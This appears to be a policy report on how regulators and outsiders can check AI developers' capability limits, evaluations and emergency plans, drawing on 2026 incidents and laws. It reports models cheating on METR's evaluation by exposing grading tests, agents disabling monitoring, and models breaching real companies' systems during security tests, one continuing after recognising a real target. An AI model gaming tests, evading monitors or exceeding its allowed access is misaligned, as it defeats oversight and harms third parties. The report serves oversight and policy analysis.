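An outsider judging a capability limit usually starts with the published rule. The developer tests its model against that rule and uses the result as a proxy for what the model can do. The outsider can read the rule and sometimes the result, but can't observe the capability itself until the model uses it.

A company can change a safety rule before it applies. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but its policy didn't include the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that the promise had covered, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme and that its current policy does define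 thresholds for the fourth level. Both of Anthropic's points are fair, but the company's main version history didn't mention the change, so readers had to find it in a marked-up PDF.

A stable rule also leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, because faster progress brings the risks of advanced models closer. In a public report in August 2026, it acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below double and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to double. METR, which had access to both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that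 the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Test results can also misrepresent a model's abilities, because testers sometimes fail to bring an ability out and because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) warned of the second problem in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. Outsiders can also test only the models they have access to. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress hadn't sped up much, apart from one jump. Data on Anthropic's internal models makes that argument hard to maintain.

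### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a single measurement can be. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

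GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its draft answers, and that code revealed the tests METR would use to grade them. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR (2026) scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
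|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

The estimates run from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. The interval around the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is this wide because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks.

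If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the same model, on the same test runs, would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. The right method depends partly on the law's purpose. A customer who wants software written honestly should count cheating as failure. An official worried about hacking should treat cheating as evidence of hacking ability, because the model found and exploited weaknesses in a computer system.

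METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't treat it as fully independent of OpenAI.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

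METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If the next model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether it had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, because ordinary tests before release can't show this.

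### What a clean record proves

If testers try 300 times to get past a model's filters and fail every time, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1% (3 divided by the number of attempts), assuming the attempts are independent. At a 1% success rate, attackers who tried 10,000 times would get through about 100 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures.

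One successful attack is enough to show that a capability limit can be bypassed. Once a model is on sale, rivals and independent researchers can help test its limits, because they can attack it without the developer's permission. They can't do this with a model that the developer uses only internally. Limits on computing power are easier to verify, because inspectors don't have to judge what the model can do.

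### What a plan can show

A developer can show outsiders four parts of an emergency plan: the triggers, the name or role of the person with authority, the results of drills, and a working shutdown. The shutdown is probably the most convincing evidence available under either approach. An inspector can ask the developer to shut down a model, then send it requests and confirm that it doesn't answer. No similar test can show that a model lacks an ability.

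A demonstration tests only the switch and model in place that day, with staff who knew the inspector was coming. Ten successful shutdowns in a row are still consistent, at the same 95% confidence, with a switch that fails about a quarter of the time.

Other parts of the plan have to stay secret. If a developer publishes exactly what its monitors look for, attackers can avoid setting off an alarm, and a model might learn to do the same if the text ends up in its training data. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A list of the hospitals that depend on a model would also help anyone who wanted to attack them. A regulator can read these details in confidence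 and tell the public whether they are adequate, much as Mengesha's registry would publish scenarios but restrict access to most plans.

Outsiders can look at what a developer would lose by shutting a model down, whether its customers have a backup, and what its staff did in earlier incidents. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can inspect a developer's willingness to act in an emergency. If a regulator had known that OpenAI let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026, that would have been better evidence than a signed promise.

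| Evidence | The public or a rival | A regulator with access to records |
|---|---|---|
| The written limit | Can read it if the developer publishes it | Can read it, including old versions |
| Test results | See the developer's summary; can retest released models | Can see raw results, including those for internal models |
| The actual ability | Can prove that a limit has failed, but not that it holds | The same, with more models to test |
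| Triggers and authority | See a summary | Can read them in full |
| A working shutdown | See it only if the developer invites witnesses | Can ask for a live demonstration |
| The will to act | Can judge from past conduct and from what a shutdown would cost | The same, with better records |

A plan can look complete and still fail the first time anyone uses it. A reviewer can check that the power-company plan has an alarm, a duty officer and an off switch. But the officer might log in to the shutdown console through the same account system that the agent has just broken into, and so be locked out during the emergency. The alarm might depend on software that the agent can disable. The off switch might cover last month's model but not its replacement. The written plan lists every item but doesn't show these faults, which lie in what the items share.

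Customers and attackers test capability limits on released models every day, so flaws tend to become known quickly, though attackers may keep quiet about the ones they find. Emergency plans get a less demanding test, and their faults can build up unnoticed for years. Outsiders should therefore trust an unused plan less than a limit that people have been attacking for a year, even if the plan is better written.

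### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 is the first US law regulating frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model they release, summarise their risk assessment and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold as California's law, as Lawfare notes, so a small company with a dangerous model could escape both.

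Under the EU's code of practice, developers give regulators their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries of both when this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Regulators therefore see more than the public does.

These laws make developers describe their safeguards, but a description doesn't show that they work. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

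The state alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI wasn't transparent, though the court hasn't ruled on the allegations. The attorney general was still making this complaint ten months after SB 53, the strictest disclosure law in force in the country, took effect in his state.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can address this gap because an auditor can compare what a developer wrote with what its staff did. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can see and what happens if the developer fails. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill along with California's and New York's, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks transparency is enough, according to The Decoder. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.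 Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw models, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

Federal checks are weaker. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues.

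### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and since October some evaluators have worked inside the companies they examine. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

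Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier.

In METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was measuring. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator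 who can read it in confidence.

METR partly addressed the problem by publishing a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know how much of the argument depends on it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

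The terms restrict the assessors more than the September promise suggested. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information for reasons such as security. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce's first project lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers, who have a grievance because OpenAI recently fired them, call the agreements a retreat from the promise.

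One of Apollo's terms is worth copying. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Evaluators need enough time as well as access. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

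Money can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already run a business group together. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

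Outsiders also need to compare companies, and an evaluator who works with only one can't help much with that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the review behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The review gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier evaluations had, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. A rival deciding whether to slow down would learn more from regular reviews like this than from four reports on OpenAI alone.

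### The White House accord

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

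This structure makes sense for one company, but it gives outsiders little to compare. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one signatory could hire a strict evaluator and another a friendly one. The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It may still matter, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, and critics and prosecutors can quote a public commitment against a company that breaks it.

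| Check | What outsiders get | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Developers' rules and their own accounts of risk | Legal duty for large developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed reports for regulators, summaries for the public | Legal duty; the code is one way to meet it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An audit | Provided for in state legislation |
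| Federal order of June 2026 | Government access before release | A request |
| Embedded evaluators | Findings, with redactions | A contract whose terms the company negotiates |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, whose reports go to the company's board | Voluntary |

Almost all of these checks concern limits, testing and monitoring. None of the accord's four layers, as Business Standard describes them, is an emergency plan, and OpenAI did not include a live shutdown among the subjects it gave its assessors. A shutdown is easier to demonstrate than almost anything else a developer claims, so the gap seems to exist because nobody has asked for a demonstration.

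### Evidence to ask for

A regulator, an insurer or a large customer can ask a developer for the items below. A missing item doesn't prove the safeguard is bad, since the developer may have a good reason to withhold it. In that case, the developer should be able to give the reason and name someone independent who has seen the evidence.

For a capability limit:

| Evidence | What its absence suggests |
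|---|---|
| The rule, with dated copies of every earlier version | The developer may have loosened it without announcing the change |
| The result that would count as crossing the threshold, fixed before testing | The developer can decide after seeing the score |
| Scores under each reasonable way of scoring, with their uncertainty | The headline figure may depend on one choice |
| The testers' hours, tools and attempts to bring out the ability | A low score may reflect a weak test |
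| Results for the most capable internal model | The danger may be in a model that outsiders can't reach |
| The evaluator's contract, source of funding and list of redactions | The evaluator may have found something it can't publish |

For an emergency plan:

| Evidence | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|
| Triggers that staff can observe, tried out on past incidents | Staff may argue about whether to act while the harm grows |
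| A named role, with a deputy, that can stop expensive work without asking | Nobody on duty may have permission |
| A recent, timed shutdown with an independent witness | The switch may be slow or broken |
| Drill results that list faults and repairs | The drills may be too easy, or nobody has held any |
| A shutdown route and monitors that the model can't reach | One failure could disable both the alarm and the switch |
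| An up-to-date list of the model's copies and of the customers who depend on it | A shutdown could miss a copy or cut off a hospital |
| A tested backup, and a penalty for failing to act | The person in charge may decide that a shutdown costs too much |

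## Choosing safeguards when the developer may be unsafe

A developer that doesn't supply the evidence in those lists may never have collected it, may be hiding something, or may work in a country where no regulator can make it answer. The reason matters because nearly every capability limit and emergency plan relies on the developer to do some of the work, and different developers fail at different parts of it.

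### Five kinds of unsafe developer

A careless developer intends to follow the rules but checks badly. It runs weak tests, doesn't ask its suppliers about their setups, and hasn't recently tested its off switch. Its capability limits may fail without it noticing. It will usually cooperate once someone points out a failure, so outside warnings help a great deal.

A developer that cuts corners under competitive pressure knows what the rules require and what it would lose by following them. It will probably keep a capability limit that also binds its rivals, but it may loosen a limit it set for itself once a rival gets ahead. In an emergency, its monitors may work well, but the manager in charge has a reason to ask for more evidence before taking a profitable model offline.

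If a developer knows about a danger and hides it, limits that rest on its own test reports are worth very little. A cap on training compute is more reliable because outsiders can check it. After an incident, the developer may still shut the model down, since a second one would be harder to hide. But the victims won't know to replace their passwords, and other developers whose models have the same fault won't know to look for it.

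A developer may be outside the regulator's reach because it is based abroad or is too small for the law to cover. Governments can still restrict the chips it buys. Responders can block its traffic, disconnect the systems it is attacking, or ask its own government for help.

Even a careful, honest and law-abiding developer can't switch off a model after releasing its weights openly, so its safeguards have to be in place before release and survive tampering. As Leicht points out, this rules out the filters that persuaded US officials to accept Anthropic's Fable 5. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. In August, the Trump administration told companies that open-weight models would fall outside its planned voluntary testing, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Federal testing would then skip the models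 for which a check before release matters most.

| Developer | Parts of a limit that still work | Parts of an emergency plan that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Simple limits that someone else checks, such as a blocked internet connection | Decision and, if the switch works, shutdown, once an outsider raises the alarm |
| Cuts corners | Limits that bind its competitors equally | Detection; shutdown, if someone outside the company can order it |
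| Conceals | Limits that outsiders can measure, such as chips and electricity | The victims' own defences; perhaps a quiet shutdown |
| Outside the regulator's reach | Restrictions on chip sales; limits agreed between states | Blocking its traffic, disconnecting targets, warnings between governments |
| Releases open weights | Whatever it does before release, especially filtering the training data | Disconnecting targets, cutting off rented computers, fast repairs |

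A company can fit several of these descriptions and move from one to another. Regulators also have trouble telling which ones apply, because a developer that has found no problems and one that is hiding problems both file no reports.

### The calculation with a worse developer

The expected-loss formula started from a compliance of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the danger came from developers who keep to the limit. Suppose compliance is only 0.3. The other invented values stay the same, except that in the last column the chance of detecting a failure in time also falls from 0.7 to 0.3, because the developer that ignores the limit also runs the monitors.

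| Policy | Compliance 0.9, detection 0.7 | Compliance 0.3, detection 0.7 | Compliance 0.3, detection 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Limit alone | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Response alone | 3.24 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Both | 0.91 | 2.46 | 3.23 |

When only compliance falls, the emergency response becomes the better single measure. This seems to support relying on emergency plans for untrustworthy developers only if someone else is monitoring them. When detection falls too, the response succeeds about 17% of the time instead of 39%, and the capability limit is again the better measure, though neither works well. The two measures are equally effective when detection is about 0.48, so a policymaker has to know who does the detecting to rank them.

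Two safeguards run by the same developer also tend to fail together, so the second protects least where the first is weakest. Suppose two developers each account for half of the danger, a good one with the values in the first column and a bad one with those in the last. The good developer then contributes 0.45 to the expected yearly loss and the bad one 1.61, or 78% of the total.

### One tester, four developers

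In 2026, models from four developers got into real companies' systems during security tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all used the same outside tester, Irregular, and that Irregular considers the breaches a single issue. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

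| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth | January | A further search, in August | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Probably May | Irregular told it, in late July | 5 August, after a press report that day |
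| Google | May | Irregular told it, at the end of July | 18 September, after a press report |

None of the four companies caught the problem while it was happening, and their own monitoring missed it for months. The discovery began when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the three organisations affected. Irregular notified OpenAI of a case involving OpenAI's models on 29 July, and told Google and Meta at about the same time. OpenAI's disclosure had led to the fault being found at all four companies in about ten days.

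Anthropic could reach two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected anything, although in the most serious case the model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's first review also missed a set of test sessions, and CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the January incident therefore went undetected until August, about seven months later.

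Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because even normal logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like hacking. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a bad one, and would have needed to read about 15,000 to have a 50% chance. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been far easier, but nobody did it thoroughly enough.

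Constantin sees this as a failure to manage a supplier, since four developers separately losing control of their models would be a different and more alarming problem. That is a fair account of the cause, but it doesn't explain the delay, because each developer could have checked the supplier's work.

### Whether a limit or a plan would have helped

A limit on release could not have prevented these breaches, because they happened during tests. Developers switch off many safeguards in such tests to measure what the model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

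A threshold on hacking ability wouldn't have helped much either. Irregular says that the main target lacked common protections and that most frontier models could easily break in. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-protected systems, so a model could fall far short of it and still breach such a target. A threshold low enough to prevent the breaches would have stopped most frontier models.

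A limit on access would have worked if someone had tested it. Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, Semafor reported. Real attackers use the internet, though, and Irregular argues that tests without it are less realistic. If the tests make models look less dangerous than they are, developers will set their other limits too loosely. A monitored connection to a short list of approved systems might be a reasonable compromise for the few tests that need one.

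An emergency plan couldn't have stopped the breaches, because nobody raised an alarm. In the formula, the chance of detecting them in time was close to zero, so the response would have prevented almost no harm. The response mattered more afterwards, when Anthropic stopped its tests and contacted the victims within four days of starting its search, as a careless but honest developer should.

The Google case ended better because Gemini stopped by itself, not because of a plan. The company's security executive Heather Adkins told AFP that it did so in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Anthropic's newest model also stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but the older Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few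 cases. It is good when a model stops itself, but regulators can't rely on that happening.

Google also decided that it didn't need to tell the public. Its reason, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, was that Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Google says it informed the three businesses. By then Irregular had fixed the fault, so Google's silence probably didn't cause further harm, but it kept outsiders from knowing for seven weeks that a fourth developer was involved. Meta said more, and sooner, but only after The Information had reported the breach. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

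None of this shows that any of the companies lied. But in a separate case, according to CNA, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have missed the incident.

### Detection by third parties

The obvious remedy is to have someone else detect failures. If outsiders independently catch half of all failures in time and an unsafe developer catches 30%, together they catch 65%. With compliance at 0.3 and both measures in place, this lowers the expected loss from 3.23 to 2.56, nearly as low as when the developer's own detection was good.

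The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that this can work. It found unauthorised activity by models in its own tests, investigated it and shared the details with OpenAI. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the institute also published a report that named the models, gave the number of incidents and stated when they were detected, and it committed to an independent review.

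The objection is that third parties can be careless or have conflicts of interest too. In the four developers' tests, the outside tester, Irregular, caused the fault. It was also slow to inform the public, because the developers are its customers. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing its account, out of respect for their processes. But The Record's article about that account could name only three affected developers, not including Google. Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents or say whether it had told regulators. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

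A law could deal with the conflict by requiring testers to report breaches directly to a regulator and the victims, whatever their contracts say. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing customers over a report, because their competitors would have the same duty.

Outside detection also burdens careful developers, because those that search harder find more incidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents partly because it searched more than 141,000 test runs. A developer that searched none would have found nothing to disclose. One criterion for good rules in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is that they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Regulators could meet this criterion by asking how many runs a developer searched, and by being more lenient about incidents the developer found itself than about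 those others found.

The developer can't be the only one who decides what to search. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an agreement between Anthropic and METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. This is sensible because Anthropic's own first review left out some sessions. The initial agreement lasts only eight weeks.

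### Duties on cloud and chip suppliers

Governments can also put duties on the companies that sell or rent out computing power. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, communication networks, power, production and robots. Responders who control these can contain the system without the developer's help. If the developer is abroad, restricting chips may be the only limit a government can enforce by itself.

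Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when detection works poorly. That seems too optimistic, because in the 2026 test breaches nobody knew for months that there was anything to contain. Control over a data centre would have been useless until someone found out.

Suppliers can't fill that gap easily. A cloud company knows how much computing power a customer uses and can notice a large training run, but it can't tell from this whether a model is behaving well. The test runs in which the breaches happened would probably have looked ordinary. To learn more, the company would have to read its customers' data, including the confidential data of careful customers. A duty on cloud companies also wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

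Leicht objects on political grounds. AI depends on expensive, centralised infrastructure, so a government that controls chips and hosting can decide who may use AI, and could use AI to keep that control. He expects that hosting companies will need permission to run a model, and he would accept a good deal more misuse in exchange for wider access.

Narrow duties would avoid much of this. A cloud company could verify the identity of its largest customers, report very large training runs, and keep a staffed phone line for requests to cut off a customer. Officials who wanted to see what a customer was doing would need a court order.

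### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who report dangers can expose a developer that hides them, which few other remedies can do. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers in the same law that requires incident reports. Two bills would create the reporting duty. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether an incident involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover some models that a company uses only in-house. Such a duty makes it an offence not to report an incident, and protecting whistleblowers makes the offence more likely to be discovered.

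If a 72-hour rule had covered Google's case, the company would have had to report it in early August. Instead, the case became a news story in mid-September. It is uncertain whether the breach would have counted as critical, since Google thought its model had behaved acceptably in the end. The report would also have gone to the government, and not necessarily to the public.

Whistleblowers can only report what they know, and no one at Anthropic seems to have known about the breaches before the review, so even the best legal protection would not have revealed them sooner. Whistleblower protection helps expose what a company conceals but does almost nothing about carelessness. Secrecy laws may weaken it further. Leicht notes that the US government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier models, and he wants protection to extend to people who work where AI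 companies and the defence sector meet.

Companies can also object that a leak may reveal security details, or that an employee may be wrong. The burden could again fall on careful companies, because staff who argue about risks in writing produce many alarming sentences that a complaint could quote. A company that fears complaints may write less down. Protecting reports to a regulator, which can check them in confidence, would reduce this problem more than protecting only reports to the press.

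### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model until it has satisfied a regulator. A developer that conceals problems has to produce evidence before it can earn money, and a developer under competitive pressure knows that its rivals have to wait too. The regulator can attach conditions, such as an outside monitor or a tested off switch, and withdraw the licence if the developer breaks them.

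In the unsafe case, where compliance and detection are both 0.3, a licence would have to raise compliance to about 0.5 to do as much good as the outsiders who catch half of all failures. That looks achievable for large companies within one country. But a licence would not constrain developers abroad, and withdrawing it would be pointless once a developer has published the model's weights.

A licence to release models wouldn't have prevented the test breaches either. A licence for test facilities might have, if it had required an inspector to try the internet connection before the first test. Many countries require similar licences for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

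The main objection is that a licence gives officials a great deal of power. Leicht would rather see Congress pass a modest law soon, because laws written in a hurry tend to give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid new regulatory machinery that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

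Licensing can also be hardest on honest applicants. A careful developer reports its doubts and waits while the regulator examines them, whereas a careless one has none to report. Unless the regulator runs its own tests, it may approve the developer that reports fewer doubts.

A weaker alternative is an investigator who can demand records but can't regulate. Leicht mentions the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes this way, and would like independent organisations to have the same powers. Such an investigator could have asked Irregular in early August how many developers the fault had affected, and would have learned about Google six weeks before the public did. But it would still have needed a first disclosure to know whom to ask.

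### Liability with insurance

Liability works badly if victims may fail to sue, as in Shavell's model. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know they were victims until Anthropic told them, which gave them the chance to make a claim. A developer that had kept quiet would probably have paid nothing.

Courts could correct this by awarding higher damages against a developer that concealed a breach. If one in four concealed breaches comes to light, damages of four times the harm would make concealment cost as much, on average, as paying for every breach. Nobody knows the real fraction, but even a rough multiple is better than letting developers profit from concealment.

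Victims also need someone who can pay. The developers blamed a mistake in Irregular's test setup, and a victim could spend years arguing about which company had misunderstood the other. The law could let the victim collect from the developer, which could then recover some of the money from the tester. This would give developers a strong reason to check their testers before the next test.

Compulsory insurance covers harm that a developer's own assets are too small to pay for, and a good insurer also inspects the developers it covers. Suppose every developer needs cover of 100. A careful developer has a 5% chance each year of a breach that uses all of it, and a hasty one has a 25% chance. If the insurer can tell them apart, it charges the careful developer at least 5 a year and the hasty one at least 25. At those minimum premiums, haste costs an extra 20 a year, which is more than the extra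 10 it earned in the earlier example of the careful and quick developers.

If the insurer can't tell careful developers from less careful ones and has equal numbers of each, it has to charge everyone 15. The careful developer pays 10 more than its risk justifies and gains nothing from being careful. Some careful developers will speed up, and the premium will rise towards 25. Insurers therefore need the kind of evidence a regulator would ask for, and they have few past AI losses to work from.

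Insurance also covers losses only up to the policy limit, so premiums weakly reflect the risk of the worst cases, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Sharing the burden of extra checks

All these remedies burden careful developers, and the formula gives a rough idea of when that is worthwhile. For example, the outside detectors who catch half of all failures reduce the expected loss by only 0.11 when they watch a good developer, with compliance of 0.9 and detection of 0.7. When they watch the unsafe developer, with both values at 0.3, they reduce it by 0.67. If watching adds a loss of 0.3 a year in either case, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the developer is unsafe is above about one in three.

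Few regulators will be able to reliably estimate the chance that a developer is unsafe, but they can look for warning signs. A developer gives more reason for concern if it learned of a breach from its supplier, or disclosed one only after a newspaper reported it, than if it found and reported the breach itself. Every developer could face cheap checks, such as a tested block on internet access and a witnessed annual shutdown. Developers that show warning signs could also have an outside monitor for a year or two. The monitoring could end once independent searches of the developer's records had found nothing it hadn't already reported.
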